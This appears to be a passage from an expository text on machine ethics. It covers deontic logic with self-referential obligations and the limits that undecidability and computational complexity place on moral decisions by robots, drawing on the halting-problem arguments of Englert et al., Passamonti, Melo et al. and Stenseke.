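1. O⌜κ⌝ → (κ → A) (from κ → (O⌜κ⌝ → A), because RW lets the two conditions change places).
2. O⌜κ⌝ → (O⌜κ⌝ and (κ → A)) (from line 1).
3. O⌜κ⌝ → O⌜A⌝ (from line 2, by the formula).
4. O⌜O⌜κ⌝ → A⌝ (from line 3, by Mally's axiom III).
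5. O⌜κ⌝ (from line 4, by the formula, because O⌜κ⌝ → A implies κ).
6. O⌜A⌝ (from lines 3 and 5).

Every sentence is again obligatory. Line 2 uses O⌜κ⌝ twice, once as it stands and once to obtain κ → A, and the "and" in Mally's axiom lets this double use replace contraction. RW with Mally's axioms is therefore safe for an obligation operator but not for an obligation predicate.

### RW with different axioms

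The principles of Goble's system DR.2, which include K, D and necessitation, work better. Adding them to RW instead of R lets the code also include "obligations ought to be fulfilled" and "duties ought to be duties".

A model with degrees of truth shows that this combination does not make everything provable. The model again has an actual and an ideal situation, and in both, O⌜A⌝ has the degree that A has in the ideal one. Ordinary facts have degree 0 or 1. Every theorem of RW is also a theorem of Ł and so has degree 1, as do the principles about duty. For example, K has degree 1 because O⌜A → B⌝ and O⌜A⌝ → O⌜B⌝ always have the same degree.

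In the ideal situation, δ must have the same degree as its own negation, so it has degree ½. If the house does not burn down there, κ also has degree ½. The rule ρ can have degree 1 in the ideal situation, which makes it obligatory, but it has degree 0 in the actual situation because the door is unlocked. Nothing with a degree below 1 is provable, so the code does not prove that the house burns down or that it ought to. It also does not prove OA → A or A → OA for every A, since the unlocked door is a counterexample to both.

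The argument assumes that the logic lets one name replace another when the code proves that they name the same sentence. It also assumes that the self-referential rules form a finite list, refer only to one another and to ordinary facts, and use only "and", "or", "not" and "if". With these connectives, a small change in the degrees of the parts changes the degree of the whole only slightly, so Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that suitable degrees exist. The argument does not extend to rules about infinitely many sentences. The degree of such a rule is the lowest degree among its instances, or the limit they approach if none is lowest, and it can jump when the degrees of the instances change only slightly.

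The model also leaves open whether RW can avoid the one-way principles' problem of vacuous commitment. Ł accepts the formula behind it, ¬A → (A → OB), so a model based on Ł cannot show that the formula is unprovable in RW. It is unprovable for an obligation operator, since even R with these axioms does not prove it, but this remains to be shown for a predicate with self-reference.

Giving up contraction makes everyday reasoning harder. RW lacks the theorem (A and (A → B)) → B, and the robot can no longer reject an assumption merely because it implies its own negation. "A or ¬A" is no longer a law. But all regular sentences, such as "the door is locked" and "the door ought to be locked", have degree 0 or 1 in the model. The designer can therefore restore contraction wherever the repeated assumption is regular, and a program can check from a sentence's text whether it is regular.

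## Moral questions that no program can decide

A consistent moral code can still raise questions that no program answers correctly in every case. Several authors have argued from this that there are limits to how moral a machine can be.

### The halting problem

Some programs finish, and others run forever. The halting problem asks for a single program that can take any program and any input and tell whether the one will finish on the other. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that there is no such program. Englert, Siebert and Ziegler (2014), in *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, give a short version of the proof:

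1. Suppose that a program, Checker, always answers correctly.
2. Use it to build another program, Reverser. Given the text of a program B, Reverser asks Checker whether B finishes when its input is B's own text. If Checker answers yes, Reverser runs forever. If Checker answers no, Reverser stops.
3. Now give Reverser its own text. If it finishes, Checker must have answered yes, so it runs forever. If it runs forever, Checker must have answered no, so it stops.

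Both cases lead to a contradiction, so Checker cannot exist. Half of the problem is still solvable, because if a program finishes, we can find out by running it and waiting. If it never finishes, there may be no moment when we can safely conclude that it won't.

Rice's theorem of 1953 extends the undecidability of the halting problem to every question about a program's input and output, except those with the same answer for all programs. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) proves it with a construction that also works for a care robot. For any program B, we can write software that first runs B and then, if B finishes, opens the medicine cabinet to everyone. This software is dangerous if and only if B finishes, so a perfect test for dangerous software would solve the halting problem.

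### Undecidable and inconsistent

A question is undecidable if no program answers all its instances correctly. A single code is inconsistent if it proves a contradiction. Turing's proof derives a contradiction only from the assumption that Checker exists, so it does not show that any code is inconsistent.

An inconsistent code in classical logic is easy to decide because it proves every sentence, but a consistent code may be undecidable. Stenseke (2023), in *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics*, recalls that Turing and Alonzo Church proved this for first-order logic, which can make general statements about things. A robot's search for a proof may therefore never end, and the same is true in the relevance logics R and KR.

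The same limit affects designers who test whether a first-order code is consistent. A systematic search will eventually find a contradiction if there is one, but will run forever if there isn't, and no other method settles every case.

Undecidability also differs from incompleteness. Kurt Gödel proved that if a consistent code includes enough arithmetic and a program can list its axioms, then the code can neither prove nor refute some sentence. That result concerns one sentence in one code, and a stronger code may prove it.

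### The robot and the suspect engineer

Englert and colleagues present four versions of the trolley problem. In the first, no choice is right. In the next two, a right choice exists but a bystander cannot recognise it, because a villain may change her mind or because the bystander does not know that a switch has rusted solid. The fourth removes these difficulties.

In that version, the villain is an engineer who claims to have reformed. She delivers software to control the railway's switches. On some input, such as a particular date, it might send a trolley onto a track where people are working. A robot detains her while it examines the software. The robot should release her if the software would never do this, and keep her in custody otherwise.

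Exactly one option is right, the robot has the complete source code, and the software is deterministic. The engineer also promises that the software responds to every signal within a time proportional to the signal's length. Even so, no program can make the right choice for all the software she might deliver:

1. Take any program B with any input y.
2. Write switch software that, on receiving a signal of length n, runs B on y for n steps.
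3. If B finishes within those steps, the software sends the trolley to the closed track. Otherwise it sets the switch safely.
4. The software always responds promptly, but a dangerous signal exists if and only if B eventually finishes on y.

A robot that judged all such software correctly would therefore solve the halting problem.

The argument assumes that the robot can compute only what a Turing machine can, that signals can have any length, and that the robot must be right about all possible software. It does not cover unintentional programming mistakes. Englert and colleagues give the robot unlimited time, which makes its task easier, and make no claim about what a human guard could do.

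The robot can test one signal after another, so it will eventually find a dangerous signal if one exists. If it holds the engineer until it can prove the software safe, it will never release a guilty engineer, but it will hold some innocent engineers forever because it can't prove their software safe.

Englert and colleagues conclude that autonomous weapons cannot always act morally, even when a right choice exists. They worry that a government could excuse a weapon's crimes as "provably unavoidable", which they consider a misuse of the theorem. They would prefer that nobody develop such weapons. For autonomous robots in general, they want a registered legal custodian to be responsible for the robot's offences, and producers to supply a computer-checkable proof that the software meets its specification.

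Requiring a proof also answers the government's excuse, because a government that deploys a weapon without a proof of its safety has chosen to take the risk. No program can find a proof or a counterexample in every case, but a program can always check a proof that someone supplies. If the engineer had to deliver a proof with her software, the robot would only have to check it. She might write safe software that she cannot prove safe, but she could then write something simpler.

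### An argument that machines cannot be moral

Passamonti (2024), in *Why Machines Can't Be Moral*, draws a broader conclusion from the halting problem. His argument has six premises:

1. A yes-or-no moral question asks whether an action has some moral property, such as being permissible.
2. Human-like moral reasoning also requires the action to be consistent with the agent's earlier moral commitments.
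3. An artificial agent is a Turing machine. Such a machine can refer to its own program, so it can in principle make this comparison.
4. A moral agent must reach new decisions in all circumstances and in time. An agent that continues with its last plan because its calculation has not finished is not acting morally.
5. By the halting problem, no "Moral Checking Machine" can determine with certainty whether an artificial agent will reach a decision or calculate forever.
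6. If the agent has learned its principles from data, people cannot understand its knowledge base, so they have no other reliable way to tell in advance.

He concludes that such an agent is not a moral agent. His example is a military drone that has decided to bomb enemy aircraft. Civilians then gather near the target, and the drone must weigh its mission against its commitments to limit collateral damage and respect international law. If the calculation never ends, the drone strikes without having decided to do so with civilians nearby.

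Passamonti leaves open whether the argument covers machines whose designers write the principles. Premise 5 applies to those machines too, because a theorem prover for an undecidable logic can search forever.

The argument has a gap even if its premises are true. Premise 4 requires the agent always to decide, but premises 5 and 6 show only that nobody can be certain that it will. An agent might always decide even though nobody can prove it. Passamonti could make such a proof a requirement for moral agency, but he would then have to explain why an agent's moral status depends on what others can prove about it.

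### "Do not execute this program"

Passamonti also imagines a machine that encounters the program "Do not execute this program". He compares it to the liar paradox, because the machine cannot determine that it should not run the program until it has run it. He thinks such a contradiction could cause an infinite loop or a crash.

The program is like a "do not enter" sign hanging inside a room. Anyone who goes in to read the sign has already disobeyed it, but that doesn't make any statement both true and false. The machine can also comply by never running the program. Even an instruction that nobody could follow would not by itself make the code prove a contradiction.

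Passamonti could reply that a machine normally has a duty to run the programs it receives. That duty would conflict with the instruction, and principle D would make the code inconsistent, but a designer can prevent this by adding an exception. No such exception would make Checker possible. The halting problem therefore supports his case better, although it limits what programs can predict and does not produce a contradiction in the machine's code.

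### Time limits and defaults

A machine can stop calculating after a fixed time and do something safe. In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) point out that developers already stop language models after a set number of steps. They also describe a filter that replaces any unacceptable output with an acceptable default. Passamonti's drone could abort unless it confirmed the strike within ten seconds, so that an unfinished calculation alone would never lead to a strike.

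The best reply is that a program that runs out of time hasn't decided the question. A default gives every unfinished case the same answer, which may be wrong. For example, the aircraft that the drone spares might go on to bomb a city. The filter also needs an acceptable output for every input, but a robot halfway through lifting a patient may have no safe way to stop. In the engineer's case, a robot that always answers must get some cases wrong.

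This reply shows that a time limit does not guarantee the right action. But premise 4 requires only a decision, and Passamonti says that a human operator who chooses to continue with the current action has still decided. If choosing a known default when time runs out also counts as deciding, the drone meets his requirement.

Time limits do not make every question about a machine decidable. Melo and colleagues claim that if a system always halts, its other properties are decidable. This is true if its inputs have a fixed size, because a tester can try all 2ᴸ inputs of L bits. The engineer's software also always halts, but its input signals can have any length, so its safety remains undecidable.

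### One machine or all machines

The halting problem rules out a single checker for all programs, but many programs are easy to check. A program without open-ended loops always finishes. Melo and colleagues note that a neural network with a fixed number of layers does a fixed amount of computation for each input. People can therefore be certain that it will produce an output even if they don't understand what it has learned, contrary to premise 6. Real computers also have finite memory, so their behaviour is decidable in principle, although a million bits of memory have 2¹˒⁰⁰⁰˒⁰⁰⁰ possible states.

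Passamonti argues that an autonomous agent often runs its network in a loop until it reaches some result, and that the loop may never end. He accepts that a drone can compute some decisions, but says that nobody can reliably tell in advance which ones. An adversary who knows how a checker works can also write a program that runs the checker on its own code and then does the opposite of what the checker predicts. We also cannot simply say that most cases are decidable because, as Englert and colleagues explain, there are infinitely many programs and the proportion that are decidable depends on how one encodes them.

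These points matter most for someone who has to judge any machine that arrives, as the railway robot does. Designers do not need a checker for all machines, because they can follow Melo and colleagues' advice to build machines from parts with proven properties. They will have to give up some safe machines that they cannot prove safe.

### Would a person do better?

Passamonti says that a human operator in the drone's position would always decide, or a superior officer would. But a person who mechanically follows the rules of a formal code could also search for a proof forever, and people sometimes freeze or decide too late. If moral agency requires always making a timely decision, then no human is a moral agent.

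One could answer that people can stop following a procedure. An operator can realise that further thought is useless, act on judgment and take responsibility for the result. It is also an open question whether a Turing machine can compute everything that human thought can do. This answer allows for a difference between people and machines but does not establish one, since a machine with a time limit also breaks off its calculation. The clearer difference is that the operator can answer for the choice, whereas people have to answer for the machine's default action.

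### Questions that take too long

A program may be able to answer a question in principle but take too long to be useful. Stenseke examines moral problems using computational complexity theory, which measures how the number of steps needed to solve a problem grows with its size, n. A problem is tractable if the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of n, such as n², and intractable if it grows faster, for example exponentially.

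Suppose a care robot can combine any of n actions, and the value of a combination is not just the sum of its actions' values. To be sure of finding the best combination, the robot must compare all 2ⁿ − 1 of them. With 30 actions, that would take about 34 years at one combination per second. This assumes the robot already knows the outcome of each combination, which may also be hard to work out.

| Task | Worst-case difficulty |
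|---|---|
| Find the best combination of n actions | Grows as 2ⁿ |
| Find the best combination when order matters | Grows as n! |
| Calculate the probability of an outcome in a network of causes | NP-hard, even approximately |
| Plan a limited number of steps with partial information | PSPACE-complete |
| Plan without a limit on the number of steps, with partial information | Undecidable |
| Check whether rules in propositional logic are consistent | NP-complete |
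| Check whether a formula is valid in K (SDL without principle D) | PSPACE-complete |

The labels in capitals mark problems for which nobody knows a tractable method, and most computer scientists believe that none exists.

Following rules can take more computation than it seems to. A robot with a stored rule for each situation must recognise the situation before it can look up the rule, and someone must have worked out that the rule is right. The Golden Rule, for example, tells people to treat others as they would like to be treated. A robot that checked two actions against five preferences for each of eight billion people would need 80 billion checks, and would have to know all those preferences. Restricting the language in which rules are written can help. Stenseke cites a tractable deontic logic whose rules use only simple statements, their negations, and obligations and permissions that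 apply to these.

Stenseke concludes that perfect moral machines are impossible if they must find the best answer even in the worst case. He acknowledges that small problems remain manageable. For example, four actions have only 15 combinations. Approximations also help with some larger problems.

He also proposes a "Moral Tractability Thesis", according to which computational limits apply to human morality too. A moral theory that guides action should therefore not require calculations that people cannot carry out. The thesis could help determine whether someone who acted wrongly lacked the time, memory or knowledge to do better.

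The proposal resembles "ought implies can", but a robot with 30 possible actions may be able to carry out the best combination and still be unable to identify it in time. The designer has to decide whether being unable to identify the best combination cancels a duty, as being unable to carry it out does. If it does not, the robot violates a duty whenever it misses the best combination. Otherwise, the robot need only choose as well as it can in the time available.
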